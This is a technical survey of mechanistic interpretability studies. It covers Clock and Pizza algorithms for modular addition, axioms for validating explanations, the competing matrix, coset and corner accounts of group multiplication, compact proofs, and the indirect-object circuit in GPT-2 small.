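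On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint between 12 and 4, while the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore compute the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The algorithm is called Pizza because these lines divide the disc into slices. It needs only absolute values, which an MLP layer computes easily.

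The method has a weak spot. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The further apart two numbers lie on the circle, the weaker the signal. For one circle, the two algorithms predict these logits:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

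To compare the Pizza and Clock algorithms, Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formula for an algorithm the network doesn't use can explain that much of the variance, a figure of about 75% would be poor evidence that a network uses the Clock.

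Two further measures distinguished the networks. The first was the similarity between the effects on the logits of small changes to each input. These effects should be the same in the Pizza, which treats both inputs symmetrically. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% in the standard transformer. The second measure is close to 0 if the correct logit depends only on the distance between the two numbers, and close to 1 if distance is irrelevant. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 in the standard transformer.

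The Pizza result probably does not overturn the original conclusion about the original network. If that network were a pure Pizza, the sines and cosines of the summed angles would explain $8/\pi^2$, or 81%, of the variance along the ten directions, but Nanda and colleagues measured 93% to 98%. The Pizza result does refute the general inference from circles to the Clock, since both algorithms need the same circles and give the same answers.

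Which algorithm a network learns also depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between constant and fully variable, and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizzas at weaker attention and Clocks at stronger attention. In wider networks, the boundary moved towards stronger attention. Some networks may combine both algorithms. Many had no circles at all. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks in these experiments were circular, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. In the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms behind these for future work.

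Later researchers have still often started from the trigonometric account. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumes it because the transformer it studies has attention, although attention alone does not guarantee a Clock. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports similar waves in a transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31, but says that fully understanding how transformers perform the task is still challenging. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) repeats the analysis on a network that produces its answers as images and finds the same trigonometric identities. A Pizza would also show waves in $a+b$ in analyses of this kind, so researchers need to check directly for dependence on $a-b$.

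### Four axioms

Nanda and colleagues mainly test each link separately. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that also covers the links together. They divide the network into successive components $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and the explanation into the same number of steps $H_1, \dots, H_n$. At each stage, two functions translate between them. The abstraction $\alpha_i$ turns the network's activations after component $i$ into values in the explanation, such as "the subject is plural". The concretisation $\gamma_i$ turns such values back into activations.

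In the table, $T_{\le i}$ stands for the first $i$ components run in sequence (a prefix), $T_{>i}$ for the remaining components, and $T$ for the whole network.

| Axiom | What has to agree | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The internal state after step $i$, when the explanation has run from the beginning | $\alpha_i(T_{\le i}(x)) = H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| 2. Component equivalence | The internal state after step $i$, when the explanation takes over the network's state just before that step | $\alpha_i(T_{\le i}(x)) = H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
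| 3. Prefix replaceability | The final output, when the explanation replaces the first $i$ components | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| 4. Component replaceability | The final output, when the explanation replaces only component $i$ | $T(x) = T_{>i}(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

Each condition should hold at every step for at least a $1 - \varepsilon$ fraction of the inputs. The component axioms test individual links, while the prefix axioms test longer and longer stretches of the chain.

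Component equivalence and prefix equivalence can differ when the network makes a mistake. Suppose an explanation has two steps, finding the subject's number and choosing the verb. On "The keys to the cabinet", the network wrongly represents the subject as singular and then outputs "is". Component equivalence holds at the second step, because the explanation's second step also gives "is" when its input is the network's own "singular". Prefix equivalence fails, because running both steps of the explanation from the original words gives "plural" and then "are".

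Palumbo and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting violations on a test set, and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Even perfect agreement therefore gives a figure slightly above zero. (Compact proofs, a method that other researchers have applied to group multiplication, derive guaranteed bounds instead of estimates.)

In their view, the original study of modular addition contains evidence resembling Axioms 2 and 4 but none for Axioms 1 and 3. However, one of its tests comes close to Axiom 1. That test uses a weighted sum of five cosines that depends only on $a$, $b$ and $c$, so it covers the chain from input to logits but not the states in between.

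### Why passing every component test is not enough

Suppose each step of an explanation satisfies component equivalence on all but 5% of inputs. The explanation can be wrong after step $i+1$ only if it was already wrong after step $i$ or if step $i+1$ adds a new error. The probability of being wrong therefore grows by at most 0.05 per step:

$$P(\text{wrong after step } i) \le i \times 0.05$$

If each step fails on 5% of inputs, the failure rate of the whole chain can reach 50% after ten steps, and after twenty the upper bound is 100%. This worst case occurs if each step fails on different inputs. If the failures are independent, the rate after ten steps is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If all ten steps fail on the same inputs, it can stay at 5%. The component tests alone do not show which case holds.

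Palumbo and colleagues prove the same bound, $i\varepsilon$, in general form. They could derive a bound for replaceability only under much stronger assumptions, that $\gamma_i$ exactly reverses $\alpha_i$ and that every component of the network is invertible. Ordinary MLP layers are usually not invertible, because they set negative values to zero and so lose information.

### A network that solves 2-SAT

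Palumbo and colleagues then tried the axioms on a new case, 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses with two alternatives each, such as "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The team trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so a network can check them all.

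The proposed algorithm does this in three steps. The first layer parses the formula into its ten clauses. The second layer, up to the hidden neurons of its MLP, checks the clauses against different assignments. The rest of the network acts as a logical "or", outputting "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is sufficiently active. Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons noticeably affect the output, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable".

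The team described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if at least one assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. In the other, a small decision tree predicts the neuron's activity and can also require that certain assignments not satisfy the formula. For example, the simpler description of neuron 29 is that it is active if false-true-true-false-false satisfies the formula. Its decision tree adds the condition that two other assignments do not.

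| | Decision trees | Simple lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted state of the 34 neurons differs from the network's | 18.2% | 30.9% |
| Final answer changes when the prediction replaces the network's state | 1.28% | 0.29% |

The decision trees do better on the internal test, but the simple lists do better on the output test. This is partly because the internal test counts a single wrong neuron among 34 as a mismatch. If errors were independent, a mismatch rate of 18.2% would correspond to an error rate of 0.6% per neuron, and 30.9% to 1.1%.

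The order is reversed because the simple lists published in the study together cover all 32 assignments. Combining them with an "or" therefore gives a perfect 2-SAT solver, which can disagree with the network only where the network is wrong. The network's error rate was 0.24%, very close to the 0.29% in the table. Any other correct solver would agree with the network equally often, however it worked inside. The low figure therefore supports the claim that the last step is an "or", but it provides almost no evidence about what the individual neurons do.

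The decision trees describe the neurons better, but their exclusions can leave all 34 neurons inactive for a satisfiable formula. The real network may still answer correctly in such cases, because several weakly active neurons can add up. The explanation loses this information because it treats each neuron as either on or off.

The output figures also depend on the translator. The team counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set it to 2 in the network when the explanation predicted "active". Without this amplification, the substitution changed 24.9% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple lists, so the explanation would have looked much worse without the auxiliary assumption that an active neuron should be set to 2.

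To see how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues damaged the first step of the explanation by replacing each clause with a random one 1% of the time, which affected more than 9% of formulas. The component scores of the later steps didn't change, because those tests take their input from the network rather than from the damaged step. The prefix scores did change, and with the decision trees the mismatch rose from 18.2% to 21.2% in the hidden neurons and from 1.28% to 3.15% in the final answer.

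Adding up the three component errors gives a worst case of about 28% for the final answer, roughly nine times the measured value. The final "or" removes most errors, because a satisfiable formula usually activates several neurons and one is enough. Component tests can hide an early error, and the bound derived from them can greatly exaggerate its effect. In this network, researchers had to run the steps together to measure the error's effect on the final answer.

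### What counts as the same state

Axioms 1 and 2 require two states to be equal, so whoever applies them must decide what counts as equal. In the 2-SAT network, the parsing step matched perfectly on the test set when "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or $x_0$" were treated as the same clause. When they were treated as different clauses, the error was 84.9%. Ignoring the order seems justified, because the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer.

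Deciding whether two states are equal is harder for modular addition, because the explanation predicts continuous numbers that never match exactly. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps of both the network and the explanation. This definition gave no mismatches on the test set, and all four axioms held with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.000335. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, Axioms 1 and 2 failed completely, with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.

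A complete failure is less serious than it sounds, because the second step produces ten numbers, a sine and a cosine at each of five frequencies, and all ten must agree after rounding. The original study's figures already suggest that this test is too strict. If a prediction explains 96% of a cosine's variance, its typical error is about 0.14, larger than the rounding interval of 0.1.

The success is also weaker than it sounds, because an internal test that counts states as equal whenever they have the same consequences is close to an output test. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what Axioms 1 and 2 can show about the network's internal behaviour. The network's values are probably close enough to the predicted sines and cosines to give the right sum, but not exactly equal to them. A graded measure, such as the average size of the error, would describe this better than a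 binary test of equality.

The translators can cause a similar problem. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a program that compares 1/x with 1/y but can be mistaken for one that compares x with y. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ can be any functions, they can convert 1/x into x, and the false hypothesis passes all four axioms. Palumbo and colleagues show that if the translators have to be linear, the false hypothesis cannot pass perfectly once the data contain more than a few different values. Researchers therefore have to report how much computation their translators perform.

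Networks with backup components also need stricter tests, because replacing one component at a time can hide an error that affects both that component and its backup. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that replaces arbitrary sets of components at once, but say that nobody can yet check it efficiently.

### Explanations that compose

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, approach the same problem through category theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with how structures combine. They separate a network's syntax, meaning its parts and the wiring between them, from its semantics, meaning the functions that the parts compute. If $f$ is a part, $f$ is its function. An explanation then consists of two mappings. $I_S$ assigns a description to each part according to its place in the wiring, and $I_C$ assigns a description to each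 function according to its behaviour. The two have to agree:

$$I_S(f) = I_C([[f]])$$

In the invented example, "copies the subject's number" is a legitimate label for the layer-3 head only if someone who studied the head's function would describe it that way. Without this condition, a label can reflect where a part is rather than what it does, and two parts with the same function can get different labels.

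The condition alone is easy to satisfy, since "a mathematical function" is a consistent description of everything. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add compositional faithfulness, which requires that each part's function can be reconstructed from its description with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. They argue that anyone who can reconstruct all the parts can reconstruct the whole by connecting them. This is true if the reconstructions are exact, but otherwise errors can grow as they pass through later parts. If each part doubles any error it receives, an error of 0.001 after the first of ten parts becomes about 0.5 at the end. The parts therefore still need to be tested together, even when each is within its tolerance.

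Their second proposal is to choose the parts that give the shortest explanation, measured in bits, among those that are faithful enough. In their example, a small classifier identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Describing the classifier as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as parts that share an intermediate result takes 1,824 bits. Removing that result from the colour part's inputs separates the two tasks and reduces the total to 1,744 bits. A shorter description isn't necessarily easier to understand, so the saving has to outweigh any added difficulty for the reader. The authors accept that this difficulty is subjective.

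The framework is theoretical, with one toy calculation, and Gauderis and colleagues leave the testing of descriptions to future work. It does offer a way to sort existing methods by what must match the original network. Some methods replace each component separately with something simpler that computes nearly the same function. Others require only that the replacement as a whole reproduce the network's output, so its individual parts need not correspond to anything in the original.

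## Group multiplication: two published explanations that conflicted

Zhong and colleagues found the Clock and Pizza algorithms in networks with different architectures, so both accounts could be right. For group multiplication, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task but published different explanations of the algorithm it learned. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens its case for auditing the field's findings with this dispute.

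### The task

A finite group is a finite set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Suppose $y$ swaps the second and third cards and $x$ swaps the first and second. Starting from ABC, $y$ followed by $x$ gives CAB, but $x$ followed by $y$ gives BCA, so the order matters. The integers modulo 113 also form a group under addition, but there the order doesn't matter.

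Both teams studied $S_5$, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five cards. The network receives two of them, $x$ and $y$, and has to predict their product $xy$, which here means $y$ followed by $x$. It has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the networks for $S_5$, and gives each candidate answer $z$ the logit

$$f(z \mid x, y) = b(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[l_i(x) + r_i(y)].$$

Each neuron $i$ has a learned number $l_i(x)$ for every possible $x$ and another, $r_i(y)$, for every possible $y$. The neuron adds the two, and the ReLU function replaces negative sums with zero. The output weights $u_i(z)$ then determine how far the result raises or lowers the logit of each candidate $z$, and $b(z)$ is a fixed bias. Any explanation has to show how a network can multiply rearrangements when each neuron can only add two numbers and replace negative sums with zero.

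### The explanation by matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, built their explanation on representations. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to every group element so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. The simplest useful one for $S_5$ is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Both are irreducible, meaning that they do not break down into smaller representations, and $S_5$ has only seven of this kind. The proposed chain has three steps:

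1. The input weights turn $x$ and $y$ into the matrices $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$.
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$.
3. The output weights compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$ for each candidate. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which is the case when $z = xy$.

For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case.

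In the team's main network, the traces of two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the input weights. Chughtai and colleagues also found the entries of $\rho(xy)$ in the hidden layer. Removing the entries for the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from assigning equal probability to all 120 answers. Removing the directions for $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ from the same layer had no effect. The team found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

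The evidence is good for the first and last steps but weaker for the multiplication. A hidden layer that computes the product $xy$ by any method will have activations that vary with $xy$, and the entries of $\rho(xy)$ are functions of $xy$. So finding those entries in the activations, and finding that the output depends on them, doesn't show that the network computed them by multiplying two matrices.

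### The explanation by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from the individual neurons. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that leave card 5 in place. A coset is the set you get by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the group. For the subgroup above, the 24 rearrangements that move card 5 to position 1 form a coset, as do the 24 that move it to position 2, and so on. Together the five cosets cover all of $S_5$.

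The team found that most neurons' learned numbers are almost constant within such cosets. In their example, a neuron responds to whether the product moves the card in position 5 to position 1. The product does this if $y$ moves that card to some position $j$ and $x$ then moves it from $j$ to position 1.

| Intermediate position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l(x)$, if $x$ moves the card in position $j$ to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
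| $r(y)$, if $y$ moves the card in position 5 to position $j$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the two positions match, the numbers cancel. If $y$ moves card 5 to position 2 and $x$ brings the card in position 1 to position 1, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron is active. An active neuron therefore means that the product does *not* move card 5 to position 1, and the neuron's output weights favour the candidates consistent with that. Some mismatches give a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of starting and final position, and together they identify every rearrangement.

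Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the group of rearrangements of six cards. By the team's measure, over 99.2% of all neurons were at least somewhat concentrated on cosets. Removing the other neurons did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. The team also tested the coset account's predictions by altering the networks. For example, reversing the sign of only one neuron input should stop the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to zero when the team did this.

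### Which links were in dispute

The teams agreed that the weights concentrate on a few representations and that the logits resemble traces, but disagreed about what the input weights store and what the hidden layer does. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, whose "matrices" are single numbers.

They also argued that cosets would produce the same logits. In the standard representation, the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$ equals the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ move to the same position, minus one. A network that only counts these cards would therefore produce logits that fit the matrix account perfectly.

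Other findings supported the coset explanation. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was about zero between neurons with related subgroups but different cosets, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation. The matrix explanation predicts neither this difference in correlation nor the constant values within cosets.

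### A structure that includes both

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern that both teams had overlooked. It is easiest to picture with four cards, each assigned to a corner of a tetrahedron. Every rearrangement of the cards then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners, and the matrices of these movements form a representation. With five cards, the figure has five corners and needs four dimensions, so the standard representation of $S_5$ has 4 × 4 matrices.

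According to Wu and colleagues, the numbers a neuron has learned are the heights of these corners along some fixed direction. In the example above, the heights are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron compares the heights of two corners: the one that $x$ moves to corner 1, and the one that $y$ moves corner 5 to. The difference is zero when they are the same corner.

This accounts for both sets of observations. A height depends only on the corner, so it is constant within a coset. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of a representation's matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input has both properties if and only if it has this form.

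Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right about the representations but did not explain the ReLU step. Stander and colleagues correctly described the cosets and the cancelling, but their account only loosely constrains the learned numbers. Many other sets of numbers cancel for matching positions, and some would give sums close to zero for mismatches too, which would make the network unreliable. The account also puts few constraints on the output weights, omits the bias, which is large in practice, and does not explain why each neuron keeps to a single representation.

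Wu and colleagues also claim that the network has a neuron, or an equivalent group of neurons, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of corners, and that all of them use heights along the same direction. When the set is complete, active neurons never lower the correct answer's logit, and the logits depend only on how $z$ differs from $xy$.

The claim also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' earlier study learned the standard representation far more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other one needs a figure with at least ten corners, and so 100 neurons instead of 25. Ranking the representations of $S_5$ by number of corners gives the same order as the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues published. This match is useful support because those frequencies came from another team's networks.

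### Why the interventions did not settle the matter

Nearly every important neuron fits both earlier descriptions. When one team removed everything outside its own explanation, it kept much the same neurons and directions as the other team would have, so both explanations passed this test.

The more specific interventions of Stander and colleagues had a different weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity alone, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. They therefore serve as a null baseline for the coset explanation.

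| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the learned numbers for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
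| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both groups. Stander and colleagues had relied particularly on the finding that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, because the matrix account does not predict this. The same replacement also lowered the loss modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU$(t)$ as $(t + |t|)/2$. The $t/2$ terms cancel across neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results, though consistent with it, gave it little support.

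### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues therefore used a different kind of test, the compact proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had introduced this method. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but a good explanation should let the verifier guarantee an accuracy close to that with much less computation.

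Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These transformers attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Testing all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation guaranteed 95.3% with about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed about $2^{21}$ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70.2% because the explanation did not match the weights exactly.

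The method amounts to ablation with the worst possible replacement values. Wherever the explanation does not specify something, the verifier uses whatever would hurt the network's performance most. Errors therefore cannot cancel each other out as they can in causal scrubbing, and a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee or requires more computation.

For group multiplication, the proof has four steps:

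1. The verifier builds an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the best wrong one in the idealised network. If the explanation by corners holds, this margin is the same for every $x$ and $y$, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, it calculates an upper limit on how much the differences between the real and the idealised weights could reduce this margin.
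4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is greater than this limit. On these pairs the real network must be right.

Suppose the margin for some pair is 10. If the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the network's answer to that pair is certainly correct. If the limit on the reduction is 12, the pair does not count towards the guarantee, even if the network answers correctly. Because the third step compares weights, an idealised network that gives the right answers by a different method would normally give no guarantee.

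Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Using their explanation, they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. This took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for testing every pair, not counting the work of finding the explanation. The average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%, but the guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the explanation. Some used different directions for different pairs of corners, and others lacked some of the pairs. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%.

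The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, even those the team trained without the bias that this explanation omits. Wu and colleagues describe no separate verifier for the matrix explanation, but report that they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

The coset explanation describes real structure in these networks, and a guarantee of 0% does not refute it. Translating an explanation into a verifier involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A low guarantee could therefore come from a fault in the explanation or in its translation, which is an instance of Duhem's problem. A high guarantee is much more informative. The failures were still useful because they led the team to discover that it did not understand some of its networks.

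### How far the method reaches

The results vary even among small groups. The explanation by corners failed for 48% of the networks trained on rearrangements of four cards, and for 78% of those trained on $A_5$, the 60 even rearrangements of five cards. The team also tried to guarantee a low loss, which would also cover how confident the answers are, but got no meaningful results.

Gross and colleagues applied compact proofs to transformers with one layer and no MLP. Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks with ReLU, but still with only a single hidden layer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for explanations obtained by any method, and cites these two studies and a 2025 follow-up by Jaburi and colleagues.

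Gross and colleagues think the main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is small deviations that follow no known pattern. These deviations may largely cancel in a real network, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up. When the team simplified each of several matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This can happen in more places when a network has more layers. The team suggests estimating what typically happens instead of seeking strict guarantees, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

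## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small: one circuit, many retests

Researchers can test a network trained only to multiply group elements on every possible input. A language model does many things on an unlimited range of texts, so researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the circuit behind it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) did this for GPT-2 small, and in 2024 Miller and colleagues called the result the most studied circuit in any language model.

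The behaviour is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object. The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and things. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

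A simple algorithm solves the task: find all the names, remove any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this algorithm in three main stages.

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads obtain the same information by a detour, with the help of previous-token heads.
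2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last token, where it steers the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary".

Two "negative" name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team speculates that these heads keep the model from being overconfident. The remaining eight heads are backups.

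Because its units are attention heads, the circuit describes how information moves between positions but leaves out other processing the task needs. The team left the MLP layers intact when it tested the circuit. Ablating any one of them made little difference, except for the first, but ablating all the others together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name got the higher logit.

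### Which heads belong, and what they do

To find the heads, the team worked backwards from the output with path patching. Each prompt had a partner with three unrelated names and no repeats, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The team replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on the partner prompt. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counted from 0) reduced the logit difference most, and the team named these heads name movers. The team then looked for the heads that influence what the name movers attend to, and continued in the same way back towards the input.

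This procedure supports claims about where the circuit's heads are and how they connect, but it does not show what each head does, so the team ran separate experiments for each role.

| Heads | Claimed role | Evidence for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | Copy the name they attend to | When the team fed a name through their weights, it came out among the top five predictions over 95% of the time (average head: under 20%) |
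| Negative name movers (2) | Lower the logit of that name | With the sign of the weights reversed, the same figure is 98% (average head: 12%) |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Steer name movers away from the subject | Patching their signal makes the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads (3) | Find an earlier copy of the current token | Two do this on random tokens, but the third does not stand out there |
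| Previous-token heads (2) | Pass on the preceding token | On random tokens, they attend to the preceding token more than any other heads do |
| Induction heads (4) | Find the token after an earlier copy | Two do this on random tokens, and the other two have less clear attention patterns |
| Backup name movers (8) | Replace the name movers when these fail | Four resemble name movers, and the others behave in various ways |

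The experiments on random tokens and on the weights are especially useful because they don't rely on the prompts the team used to find the heads. If the partner prompts had led the team to the wrong heads, these experiments would probably have exposed the error.

The most detailed experiment on what a group of heads does tested the S-inhibition heads. Their output could carry the subject's name or the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, the team replaced the output of all four heads with their output on altered prompts, in which the name, the position or both pointed to the wrong person. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

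| | Position unchanged | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name replaced by a random one | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

Here $s$ is 1 for an unchanged signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a random name. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name, so GPT-2 small mainly avoids a position in the sentence rather than a particular name. "Remove any name that occurs twice" is a fair summary, but it omits the role of position.

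The team also used this finding to test an earlier connection. If the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position, altering the position in their output should do nearly as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads. Altering the position did at least 88% as much damage, while altering only the name did less than 8% as much. The team patched the whole output of these heads, which avoids the misleading results that patching a single direction can produce.

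Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have time to check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads fit the claimed role. They also acknowledge that they did not investigate how the induction heads, known for continuing repeated text, come to supply a position.

### Backup heads

The team ablated all three name movers at once to see whether it had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, copied the name instead. The negative name movers also became weaker, and one of them, head 10.7, began to increase the logit difference.

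Path patching had shown large effects for the same three heads because it holds all other heads at their normal values, which prevents backup heads from compensating. It therefore measures what a head contributes in an ordinary run, while ablation measures what the model loses after its later layers have adjusted. The name movers contribute a great deal in an ordinary run, but the model loses very little when they are ablated. Researchers who tested necessity only by ablating them would have rejected a correct account of how the model normally produces the name.

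The team included in the backup group the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the ablation, a choice it calls arbitrary. It suggests that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

### Completeness and minimality

Backup heads also show why a high faithfulness score is not enough. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $X$ work normally and the others are ablated. For the whole model $M$, $F(M)$ is 3.56, and for the circuit $C$, $F(C)$ is 0.46 lower. The circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference, which is the figure later researchers usually quote.

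Wang and colleagues added two criteria. A circuit is complete if it behaves like the model even after the same heads have been removed from both. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the incompleteness score should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose a circuit includes the name movers but not their backups, and let $K$ be the set of name movers. Removing $K$ makes the circuit fail, but the full model can still do the task using the backups. The score is therefore large, which shows that the circuit is missing components.

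A circuit is minimal if it contains no superfluous heads. For every head $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which the following score is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The researcher may remove $K$ first because a backup head makes a difference only once the name movers are gone.

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team tested a sample. When $K$ was a random set or one of the groups in the table of roles, the incompleteness score was small. The team then searched for bad cases by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, choosing those with the largest effect. This produced scores of up to 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. The resulting sets mix heads from several groups, and the team could not say what they had in common. So the circuit and the model can behave very differently once certain heads are missing, for reasons the explanation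 does not cover.

For comparison, the team built a simpler circuit without the backups, the negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but its faithfulness was comparable. The full circuit's 87% faithfulness is therefore almost no evidence for including the other 13 heads. The simpler circuit was less complete in tests with random sets and whole groups of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

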